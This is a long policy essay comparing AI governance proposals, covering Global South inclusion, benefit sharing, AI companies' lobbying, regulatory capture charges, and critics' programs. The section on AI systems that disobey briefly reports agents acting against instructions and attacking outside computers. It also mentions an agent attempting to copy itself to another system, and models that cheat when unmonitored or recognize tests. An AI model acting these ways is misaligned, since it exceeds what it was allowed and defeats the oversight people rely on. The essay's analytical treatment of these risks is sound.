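Governments and companies often respond to complaints like these by inviting more people from the Global South. In "At the Tensions of South and North" (2022), Marie-Therese Png, who co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, argues that inclusion isn't meaningful participation if the people included have no power to set the agenda. Someone else has already decided what the problem is, which solutions are worth discussing and who counts as an expert. The organizers can then cite the presence of those they invited as proof that the process was fair.

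Many countries are also excluded outright. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body looked at seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. An invitation would be an improvement for those 118 countries, but Png argues that it wouldn't be enough.

Plan A would give Bangladesh a small say over AI safety but none over its share. Its delegate could speak and vote in the Consortium on whether a way of training AI is dangerous, but the American government decides how much to pay Bangladeshis. Nothing suggests that the delegate could ask the Consortium to discuss the payment, or to compensate garment workers who lost their jobs to robots in another country.

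Asking people what they want is not particularly difficult. The Collective Intelligence Project put questions about AI wealth to 1,041 people in 64 countries. A similar survey could inform a revision of Plan A's dividend, and might show, for instance, whether people would prefer cash or power stations. On Png's argument, though, the people surveyed would still be answering someone else's questions, and nobody would have to act on the answers.

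Scholars who want poorer countries to have a say can also take catastrophic risk seriously as a problem for those countries. In a December 2024 paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Cecil Abungu and colleagues argue that poorer countries have their own reasons to worry about highly capable AI. Abungu founded the ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi that works on AI safety, so at least some African researchers make a career of this work.

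One paper can't show how widely people in the Global South share this concern, and this one was published by a Canadian institution, though its reasoning doesn't depend on who published it. Poorer countries are often less able to defend themselves against dangerous software. In 2022, Costa Rica's president declared a national emergency after a criminal gang attacked government computers, including the finance ministry's. A much more capable AI could cause similar emergencies in many countries at once, and those with the fewest security specialists would probably take longest to recover.

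The arguments made by Png and by Abungu's group are compatible. A country with no AI companies of its own to regulate can only influence what other countries do, so the more seriously its government takes the danger, the more it should want a place in the body that decides how fast AI develops.

Planners could reply that a deal has to come quickly and that too many negotiators would ruin it. Diplomats finished the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but it takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and 30 years later it still isn't in force. If a superintelligence deal failed in the same way, people in poor countries would die along with everyone else. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72 percent under the plan and 25 percent if the race continues, in estimates that Hamamoto reproduces. Lifland is not confident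 in these numbers, but a Kenyan who believed they were even roughly right should prefer Plan A without a vote to a race without one.

This is a good argument against giving every country a veto, but a much weaker one against giving them a say. The United States and China could agree on the inspections first and let the other members vote later on how to divide the benefits, so that a dispute over the benefits needn't delay the search for hidden chips.

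### Would a promised share last?

Even a generous share of AI's benefits is worth little if its providers can withdraw it at any time. Chinasa Okolo, who studies AI governance in Africa, co-wrote *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the research organization GovAI. It lists three motives for spreading AI's benefits abroad. The first is economic growth that improves lives in developing countries. The second is technological self-determination, meaning that countries can develop and govern AI themselves. The third is geopolitical, since sharing may help win cooperation on AI rules or advance the interests of the countries that host the leading companies.

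A donor's motive for sharing affects what a country is likely to receive. Money can raise incomes, but it doesn't give a country much control over technology. For self-determination, the country would need its own computing power and people who know how to use it. A donor with geopolitical motives may prefer to rent out access, which it can cut off if the recipient's government misbehaves. Sharing for geopolitical reasons can still do a great deal of good, but it may end when the donor no longer needs the recipient's cooperation.

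Plan A describes this use of benefits in Plan B, one of the alternatives it rejects. In Plan B, the American president leads a coalition against China and promises access to advanced AI and a share of the benefits to countries that "join us and play by the rules". The other countries become adversaries. When other governments ask how they can check that the United States is keeping to the rules, they get no satisfying answer. The paper considers Plan B significantly worse than Plan A, mainly because of the risk of war. Under Plan A, members can inspect one another's data centers, so they could at least check that the safety rules are being followed.

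Poorer countries couldn't enforce the payments, though. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* asks why owners of robots would keep supporting people whose work they no longer need. It suggests this support could last indefinitely within a country. If one rich person cheats on their taxes, the others' taxes still fund the courts that make everyone pay, so in effect the others act together against the cheat. But Epoch AI acknowledges that people might want a stronger guarantee than a carefully constructed set of incentives among the wealthy.

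The guarantee is even weaker between countries, because no world tax office can make Americans pay Kenyans. An American who loses half the dividend can vote against the government, as Alaskans did, but a Kenyan can't. If Congress canceled the foreign payments in 2035, American voters could share the $36 trillion saved, about $133,000 for each adult, though some would object on moral grounds.

The distribution of Covid vaccines shows how promises can fail even when nobody intends to break them. COVAX, the international program meant to supply poorer countries, planned to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered less than half of that. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India, where COVAX's main manufacturer was based, halted most exports that spring when infections surged. A government facing mass unemployment in the 2030s could put its own citizens first for similar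 reasons.

Countries do better when they have something to withhold. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu virus to the World Health Organization because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Scientists objected, with some justification, that this endangered everyone. But Indonesia's refusal led to a 2011 agreement under which manufacturers that use the shared samples commit to providing vaccines or other help in a pandemic. An appeal to fairness alone probably wouldn't have started those negotiations.

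Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives similar advice to countries that can't match the United States or China. They need enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to keep dependence "from becoming subordination", but they don't need to make everything themselves. The paper identifies AI for factories and other physical work as their best opportunity. That may suit South Korea or Germany, which already make advanced machinery, but it is less help to Malawi.

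Plan A would give even Malawi one thing to bargain with, which is permission to inspect. The two big powers don't have to trust each other, but the rest of the world has to trust both of them and rely on Washington for the dividend. Poorer countries could ask for the payment formula to be part of the treaty, so that a government that stopped paying would also lose its right to send inspectors. Carrying out that threat would be dangerous, because illegal chips could then be hidden where inspectors weren't allowed. Poorer countries would have the most bargaining power in 2029, before they signed, when the Consortium still needed their permission and had not yet paid them anything.

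## Does it matter that AI companies write some of the plans?

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote two of the main plans and sell the technology that those plans would govern. Their promises about superintelligence are less credible because they could gain from breaking them. Critics suspect that the companies' proposals serve the companies first.

### Did OpenAI oppose what it now proposes?

In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, calls the company's paper marketing copy presented as policy. He gives the example of a passage on "AI-first" entrepreneurs, in which OpenAI asks policymakers to help workers start companies that use AI for their overhead but gives neither state nor federal government a role. The passage does suggest microgrants and shared back-office services, though it doesn't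 say who would pay for them. OpenAI's own contribution to the debate is research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* compares the credits to a coupon for the company's own store.

Salvaggio's best evidence is OpenAI's lobbying record. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license powerful AI models and require independent audits. A year later California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required such audits, and OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Newsom vetoed it, but other large companies and several members of Congress had also opposed the bill, so nobody knows how much OpenAI's lobbying mattered. In 2026 OpenAI's paper recommended auditing and incident reporting.

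Salvaggio matches four of OpenAI's proposals with parts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and the bill's text supports two of the matches well. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, publish the audit report with only sensitive passages removed, and tell the state's attorney general about any safety incident within 72 hours.

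The other two matches are loose. OpenAI wants the public to have some influence over how AI behaves, while the bill mainly told officials to consider the views of groups such as academics and industry when writing regulations. Salvaggio also says the bill included CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and compares it to OpenAI's "Right to AI". The bill would only have set up a group to design the cluster, and only if the legislature later provided money. OpenAI's proposal is about getting AI products to schools, libraries and poorer communities, which is different from giving researchers their own computers.

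The bill was also tougher than anything Salvaggio quotes from OpenAI's paper. It required developers to be able to shut a model down. If a violation caused injury or damage, the developer could owe up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a $100 million training run, about the smallest the bill covered, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

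Salvaggio's sympathetic explanation is that OpenAI objected to a state making these rules, or to their details. OpenAI did say in 2024 that the federal government should make such rules. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both recently left the company, were unconvinced and wrote publicly that Altman had kept calling for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill. OpenAI also lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, and there was no higher level of government to make those rules instead, so its objection can't have been only to state laws.

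Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Goldman that the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier, vaguer documents. But he pointed to Leading the Future, a political fund that has campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. The fund's biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. His donations are weaker evidence about OpenAI than the company's own lobbying, but Goldman reports that people consider Chris Lehane, who runs the OpenAI team that wrote the paper, a force behind the fund's efforts.

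Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment was harsher. He wrote that such large changes would not happen by themselves, and called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He suggested that the industry put its lobbying money behind the agenda instead. That would test OpenAI's sincerity well, because the company would have to give something up to lobby for a binding federal audit law. In late November, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that their essay names no role for government and no means of enforcement.

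### Who would pay?

Salvaggio argues that OpenAI wants the public to pay for growth that OpenAI would profit from. OpenAI's paper moves quickly from discussing communities without access to AI to discussing government support for the energy infrastructure that AI needs. The passage quoted in *No "New Deal"* includes investment credits, subsidies and equity stakes among the possible forms of support.

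This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise that data centers will cover their own energy costs. A household whose electricity bill stays the same could still pay for a data center's power lines through its taxes. But the form of support matters, because a subsidy leaves the gains with private companies, while an equity stake would give taxpayers part of the profit from the infrastructure they paid for.

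Salvaggio's example on safety research is the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the company's computing power, but according to Salvaggio, it got 1 to 2 percent, on aging hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned publicly, and a replacement team lasted 16 months. Salvaggio says OpenAI now wants governments to fund this work, pointing to its paper's call for a stronger US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a global network of similar institutes.

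The request itself is sensible. Many of OpenAI's critics want public bodies to test its models, since otherwise the company would be checking its own work. The fair objection is the cost, but governments could charge AI companies for the tests. The US Food and Drug Administration already gets nearly half of its budget from fees paid by the industries it regulates.

What happened to the superalignment team is better evidence about voluntary promises. Nobody outside OpenAI could check how much computing power the team received, and nobody could make the company provide the rest of what it had promised. This is a strong argument for binding audits, so it counts more against OpenAI's lobbying than against its paper.

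### What can a conflict of interest show?

Lucia Velasco of the Inter-American Development Bank told Goldman that OpenAI is "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". She didn't think this was a reason to dismiss the document, and she agreed with OpenAI that governments are behind, but she wanted to make sure the company didn't also finish the conversation it had started.

Velasco is right not to dismiss it. A conflict of interest is a reason to doubt any promise that nobody can enforce and to look for missing terms, since a company is unlikely to volunteer the ones that would hurt it most. But it doesn't show that a proposal is bad. When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009, Philip Morris supported the law, and rivals complained that it would lock in Marlboro's lead. Leading health groups supported it too, because they expected it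 to reduce smoking, which it could do even if it also protected Marlboro's lead.

OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund, for example, would enroll every citizen in what Salvaggio calls "a generative AI mutual fund" and, he says, link social programs to the industry's success. Suppose the fund pays each person $2,000 a year, and a new safety law would reduce the value of its shares, and so the payment, by 10 percent. Every voter could see the $200 loss, but few would notice a disaster that the law had prevented. A company worried about strict laws would benefit if millions of voters had a stake in its share price.

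But the link to AI companies also makes the fund useful. Those companies will be worth most if AI replaces many workers, which is when workers will most need the money. If AI disappoints, the fund will pay less, but more people will still have jobs. OpenAI also suggests diversified investments, including in companies that merely use AI, so calling it a "generative AI mutual fund" is an exaggeration.

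Looking for what a company's plan leaves out is more productive. *No "New Deal"* notes that Norway taxes oil at about 78 percent and that Alaska's constitution reserves 25 percent of mineral royalties for its fund. OpenAI's paper says only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to start its proposed fund, so the companies would help decide their own contribution. A legislature could adopt the idea but set the amount itself, and it could keep AI regulators separate from the fund's managers.

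### Do outsiders escape the problem?

The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, and its Plan A expects strong opposition from the companies that do. It predicts that these companies will convince themselves that some other strategy, one that lets them keep gathering power, is best for humanity. The prediction is plausible, because the leading companies would lose their lead under Plan A.

The plan's ban on publishing the weights of the most advanced models would help OpenAI and Anthropic, though, because free models with published weights compete with their paid ones. Kokotajlo has said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban.

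Some readers suspected that an interest in power, rather than profit, lay behind Plan A. Kokotajlo complained of a stereotype that AI safety researchers care only about AI takeover and would concentrate power enormously to prevent it. He granted that the stereotype "has some basis in reality", because some past proposals fit it, and said that Anthropic's and OpenAI's current plans are as bad or worse. Salvaggio quotes an early example from OpenAI, in which Altman said that the technology should be used for the good of the world and that, where it wasn't obvious how, "the five of us would decide".

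The stereotype misdescribes Plan A, which spreads advanced AI across many companies and countries. A commenter in the same discussion made a better objection, which doesn't depend on the authors' motives. For any plan that limits power, there is a similar plan that leaves more of it with whoever is in charge. The United States and China could, for example, accept Plan A's inspections but drop its privacy protections for people who use AI. Kokotajlo replied that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments sharing power would be far less bad than one global dictator. This is a reason to prefer Plan A to an uncontrolled race, but it doesn't explain what would make the two governments keep the parts of the plan that restrain them.

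Critics also point to money and personal connections. Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of AI safety research, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic.

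Connections like these could make people slower to criticize friends and former colleagues, and they help explain why so many planners share the same assumptions. But they aren't evidence that the companies control what outsiders write. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. His group now wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, which Anthropic's shareholders would probably oppose.

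Companies can use the same argument against their critics. Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI had used its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate groups such as Encode, and had implied that Musk was secretly funding Encode. Even if he had been, that would not have made Encode's objections to OpenAI wrong.

### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it should oversee. Karpf, a critic of corporate power, makes a version of this charge when he predicts that evaluators will end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, uses the term slightly differently. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he called Dario Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture" because large companies could absorb the fixed costs and startups could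 not. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) likewise raises the possibility that the companies just want to "cement their market position". Sacks has an interest of his own, as a venture capitalist who has invested in AI startups.

Part of his argument can be checked with arithmetic. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he objects to a rule that would cover any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, about a hundredth of what leading models use. At $2 an hour for each H100 chip, training a model of that size would cost roughly $14 million. If audits and paperwork cost another $5 million, they would add more than a third to that bill, but less than half a percent to the bill for a model trained with 100 times as much computing power. A cutoff this low would therefore favor large companies,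 intentionally or not.

But a safety law doesn't need a cutoff this low. SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if it used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and cost over $100 million, so cheaper chips would not have brought small companies under the law. Sacks himself wrote in October that some of Anthropic's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). VandeHei and Allen reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and modify them. That may justify some rules for small models, but not imposing the same fixed costs on them as on the largest ones.

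Sacks was writing about a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October 2026. Safety advocates attacked the draft for nearly the opposite reason. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that, under the draft, officials could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed an imminent risk of disaster. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that it put Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety.

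The table compares the draft with SB 1047 and with Amodei's later essay.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic's leaked draft (October 2026) | Amodei's essay (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping a model | Unreasonable risk of mass casualties, $500 million in damage from certain causes, or similar harm | Foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Capabilities that have outrun safety measures, even without an imminent risk |
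| Who could stop it | A court, if the attorney general sued | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asked | A government agency, which could also block training |
| Who checks the company | Auditors it hires, under binding state rules | Registered evaluators it may pay, without licensing | Agencies or evaluators they license, some working inside the company |
| Other state AI laws | Left in place | Some overridden | Mostly left in place |

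Companies would also have paid their auditors under SB 1047, so that arrangement alone doesn't make Anthropic's draft weak. The missing standards are a more serious problem. Stanciuc quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

The leaked draft is the best evidence for the charge of capture. It seems to apply widely but give the government weak powers, which is roughly what a large company would want if it sought protection from both startups and regulators. It also fell short of Amodei's public position. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he had called for mandatory testing and said more aggressive regulation might be needed later.

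*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft. Cimino said it put ideas Anthropic had promoted for months into legal language and left out newer ones the company was still working on. Mowshowitz answered that people read a bill a company circulates as what the company is asking for, so offering weak terms invites Congress to settle for them. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part about state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

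Amodei's November essay reverses the draft's position on most of the disputed points. Parekh says the essay's proposals together come close to a license to train, because an agency could stop a training run even if no disaster were imminent. This power would affect the companies with the most capable models first, so someone who only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for it.

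Anthropic has also voluntarily delayed some of its own work. It now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). VandeHei and Allen add that it delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require, and Anthropic can end its own policy at any time.

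The essay also shows how self-interest and conviction can mix. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and other companies copy it to attract staff and customers. He says this works better if Anthropic leads, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. He may well be right, but anyone who profits from a company's success should be especially careful about believing that it makes the world safer.

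Sacks would rather have no approval system. In September, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks wanted product liability to discipline AI companies by making them pay for the harm their products cause. This would spare small companies the cost of yearly audits, and Amodei agrees that companies should remain liable. But a court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Liability can therefore add to safety rules for the most dangerous models but can't replace them.

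The next bill that Anthropic supports will be better evidence about the charge of capture than any essay. The charge would look much weaker if the company backed a law with a high cutoff, licensed evaluators and no limits on stricter state rules, and kept backing it when other companies offered a softer version. It would look much stronger if Anthropic's lobbyists asked for the low cutoff again, or gave up the power to block training in exchange for overriding state laws. Anthropic can show which it prefers through its position on the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that both Hashim and Stanciuc use for comparison.

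The effect on competition would take longer to measure and be harder to interpret. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and the market for these suppliers became about 17 percent more concentrated. Google gained market share, although it had not asked for the law. If an AI safety law had a similar effect, it would harm competition, but that alone would not prove that Anthropic had written it for its own benefit.

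## What do the critics propose instead, and would it cope with superintelligence?

AlgorithmWatch and the AI Now Institute have detailed programs, and O'Sullivan points to Indigenous groups and unions that already govern data and automation differently. All of these approaches are aimed at today's AI. But since the critics ask what the planners leave out, planners can fairly ask what the critics' proposals leave out.

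### What are the critics' programs?

AlgorithmWatch's main tool is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Before an organization starts using an AI system, it writes down what the system is for, whom it will affect, how it could violate their rights, who will supervise it and what will happen if it goes wrong. If the Dutch tax authority had done this honestly, it would have had to explain why it treated foreign nationality as a reason to suspect a childcare claim.

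Article 27 of the EU's AI Act makes these assessments compulsory for some users of high-risk AI. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, lists these users as public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge credit or certain insurance risks. A private employer that screens job applicants with AI is therefore usually exempt. CECU criticizes the lack of procedural safeguards. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a more participatory process, says the Act's preamble merely suggests involving the people affected. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which include it.

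AlgorithmWatch helped write the questionnaire in ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which takes public authorities through an assessment in five phases. Müller and Spielkamp want assessors to compare risks systematically, admit the limits of their method and consult a wide range of people. But the organization that wants to use the system carries out the assessment itself, and it may avoid having to do one by deciding that its system isn't high-risk. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency warned of such loopholes in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), after interviewing people who develop, sell and use AI.

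The AI Now Institute wants to reduce AI companies' power as well as check their products. Its 2025 report on the industry includes *A Roadmap for Action*, which sets out a "zero-trust" agenda based on the assumption that companies won't keep promises unless the law makes them. Developers would have to publish details of their training data and let independent bodies test their models from development onward. People could override an AI system's decisions, and councils of people affected by it would have a say in whether it is used.

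Under one unusual penalty, a company that trained a model on data it had no right to use would have to delete the model along with the data. The US Federal Trade Commission has already imposed this on Everalbum, a photo app that used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Under another, repeat offenders would lose the right to sell AI to the government.

AI Now also suggests banning the largest cloud companies from investing in AI startups or partnering with them. This is a competition measure, but it might have slowed the race to superintelligence more than any rights assessment, because OpenAI relied on Microsoft's money and data centers, and Anthropic on Amazon's and Google's. It would do less now that Anthropic can raise money from ordinary shareholders and Google builds its own models. A ban could even produce more companies at the frontier, making a slower pace harder to agree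 on.

### How does collective consent work?

O'Sullivan cites the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada and Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand as evidence that people can organize data and automation differently. Both hold that data about a people belongs to that people collectively, so an individual's consent isn't enough.

The critics have reasons to distrust individual consent. In the 1980s a geneticist collected blood from more than 800 Nuu-chah-nulth people in British Columbia for a study of arthritis. He later used the samples to study their ancestry without their consent.

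The Canadian center promotes four principles: ownership, control, access and possession. A researcher who wants to survey the health of a First Nation normally needs permission from its leaders as well as from each participant. A written agreement sets out the purpose, who can see the records and where they will be stored. Using the records for a new purpose requires new permission. The principles still allow large studies, such as the center's 2015–16 health survey, which covered more than 250 communities. The center publishes national results, while each community decides who may see its own.

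Te Mana Raraunga is a network that develops principles and puts pressure on the government, but it does not grant permits. Decisions about particular data belong to tribes and organizations such as Te Hiku Media, the radio station that refused to give its recordings to technology companies.

That refusal worked because the station held the recordings. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 speech recognition system, on audio from the web that included 1,381 hours of Māori. A community can set terms for an archive it holds, but it has little control over recordings that anyone can download unless the law requires developers to ask permission. AI Now's deletion penalty would help enforce such a law.

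Collective consent could also apply to superintelligence itself, because a company that builds it exposes everyone to the risk, including people who never agreed to any terms of service. The Future of Life Institute's demand for "strong public buy-in" is a call for collective consent but doesn't specify who would give it or how. Under a First Nations agreement, by contrast, a known body consents to a particular use on written terms. That model can't be copied directly. If one First Nation declines a survey, its decision holds on its own territory and the others can still take part, but a country that declines superintelligence would still live with the consequences if another country built it. Giving every country a veto would solve that problem, but it would also let a single government block superintelligence for everyone indefinitely.

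### What if an AI system disobeys?

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents acted against instructions. The table outlines how the critics' measures would apply if agents that a developer was still testing attacked outside computers, as in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

| Measure | Prevent the attack? | Detect it? | Remedy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights impact assessment | Hardly, since the duty falls on organizations that use AI | No | No |
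| Independent testing from development onward | Yes, if testers look for this behavior | Yes, if they can read the agents' logs | Partly, by providing evidence |
| Councils of affected people and a right to override | No, since the agents aren't in use yet | No | No |
| No general-purpose AI in power grids or other critical systems until it passes safety tests | No, since agents could attack a grid from outside | No | No |
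| Deleting models trained on ill-gotten data | Only as a deterrent | No | Yes, if the model learned from stolen data |
| Exclusion from government contracts | Only as a deterrent | No | No |

Independent testing is the only measure that helps at every stage, and it is also central to Amodei's plan. AI Now called for it in 2025, before these incidents. Still, an auditor who knows how to find discrimination against tenants may not think to check whether a model cheats when it isn't monitored. Some models can also recognize when they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence that they will behave well outside it.

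None of these measures would stop an attack in progress. A right to override works when a decision can wait for a person, as with a refused benefit claim, but it is little use against a swarm of agents that does its damage in minutes. Against such a swarm, a developer needs strict limits on what the agents can reach and a quick way to shut them all down.

The critics' programs also barely deal with other countries. AI Now's rules would bind companies that operate in the United States, but not a secret project in China. O'Sullivan suggests that developers could be required to show that a system is safe before deployment, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Both ideas resemble the planners' proposals, but he gives each a single sentence. Plan A, by contrast, describes in detail how to find hidden chips and what to do if a government cheats.

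Müller and Spielkamp promise "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", but the work they list for AlgorithmWatch consists of tools for rights assessments, research on how people use chatbots and investigations of existing harms. None of it would restrain a company training a dangerous model for its own use, which is a gap in the program given that promise. AI Now promises less, so the same omission there mostly reflects its priorities and its doubts about superintelligence.

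The critics can reply that a society needs working institutions before it can control anything as powerful as superintelligence. AI Now found that as of January 2025, only two American law enforcement agencies were known to have the staff to investigate AI systems themselves, and the government has since cut both teams. Amodei wants government to block dangerous training runs, which would require many more people with those skills. Regulators who learned to inspect AI companies for discrimination could later look for signs of loss of control. But a good regulator can take years to build, and some planners expect AI to automate its own research before the end of 2028.

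### Which measures could both sides support?

Both sides could support outside audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and liability, but they would design them differently.

Planners want a few specialists to have deep access to unreleased models and to keep some findings secret, because a report on how to get a model to design a weapon could help someone do it. AI Now wants independent testers too, along with tests of particular uses, and AlgorithmWatch wants affected people to take part. A model's error rate for Black tenants wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so it should be public. A law could require both kinds of audit and give both groups of auditors the same access to the company.

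Planners and AI-ethics researchers would mainly disagree about what counts as an incident that must be reported. Planners need to hear about near misses, such as an agent that tries to copy itself to another system and fails. AI-ethics researchers care more about wrongful arrests and refused benefits, which may look minor individually but affect many people. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But several of its categories require death or injury, so an attack that did little damage might not qualify. The law also does nothing for people refused a flat by an algorithm.

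In American aviation, investigators publish their reports on plane crashes, while pilots and mechanics can report near misses in confidence to a program that NASA has run since 1976. AI regulators could likewise publish reports of harm to the public and let companies report near misses in confidence, at least at first. Critics would probably want a deadline for releasing the confidential reports, given OpenAI's record with promises that nobody could check.

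SB 53's whistleblower protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That suits the planners, who worry about what happens inside the leading laboratories. The AFL-CIO wants to protect any worker who reports harm from AI, such as a nurse who sees a system endangering patients. A broader law should appeal to planners too, because data workers read a model's answers before the public does and may be the first to notice a problem.

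AI Now opposes liability rules that put all the responsibility on whoever builds or uses an application and exempt the company that made the underlying model. Planners have a different problem, because a near miss causes few losses to sue over. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for cases where a small harm reveals the risk of a much larger one. A company whose agents broke into a few computers might then owe far more than the repairs cost. A court could combine the two ideas by holding the model's developer responsible and increasing the damages.

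### Who signed the Statement on Superintelligence?

The best-known attempt to unite people against superintelligence is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on October 22, 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. It had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of October, and the institute later put the total at 134,015.

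Hardin's announcement named scientists, religious leaders, actors and retired officials, but no union leaders and none of the best-known scholars of AI's present harms. Of those named, Daron Acemoğlu was the closest to the labor critics. He is an economist who has long argued that companies use AI too much to replace workers. The announcement also named Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and ethicist who advises the Vatican on AI, but he comes from a different tradition than Gebru or Noble. Other ethics scholars and union officials may well be among the many thousands who signed later.

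Harrison Dupré noted in Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had not signed the statement. She also pointed out that it doesn't make clear that AI can do serious damage without becoming superintelligent, for example through fake pornography and chatbots that worsen mental health crises.

The institute overstated the results of its poll of Americans. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the published finding was that only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development of AI. Someone can want regulation and still want the United States to build superintelligence first. A clear majority, 64 percent, thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is better evidence of support for the statement.

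Some ethics scholars keep their distance from such campaigns. When the same institute called for a pause in 2023, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, agreed that AI laboratories were in an out-of-control race but denied that anyone was building a "digital mind", according to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. Émile Torres objected that longtermists had promoted AGI and were now alarmed by the result.

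Bender hasn't softened her position since. In the May 2026 podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on existential risk with Tegmark. The episode's description calls this a "descent into doomerism". That month Bender also told the BBC that AI companies talk up the dangers of their products to draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). This suspicion is reasonable when a company sells the technology it warns about, but it fits the Future of Life Institute less well, because the institute wants the companies to stop.

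### Have the two sides worked together?

The two sides had more success with a longer document. In January 2026 people from a wide range of groups met in New Orleans to draft *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which they released in March. It has 34 principles under five themes, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). One repeats the October statement's call to prohibit superintelligence in almost the same terms. Others require an off-switch for powerful systems and oppose AI monopolies, addictive chatbots and exemptions from liability.

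This time, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the declaration, so part of the American labor movement has formally backed a ban on superintelligence. AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, also signed. In *The Race Around AI*, she writes that people must be in charge of society and that teachers, not robots, belong in front of classrooms. Her union doesn't oppose AI as such, and it runs an academy that trains teachers to use it, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

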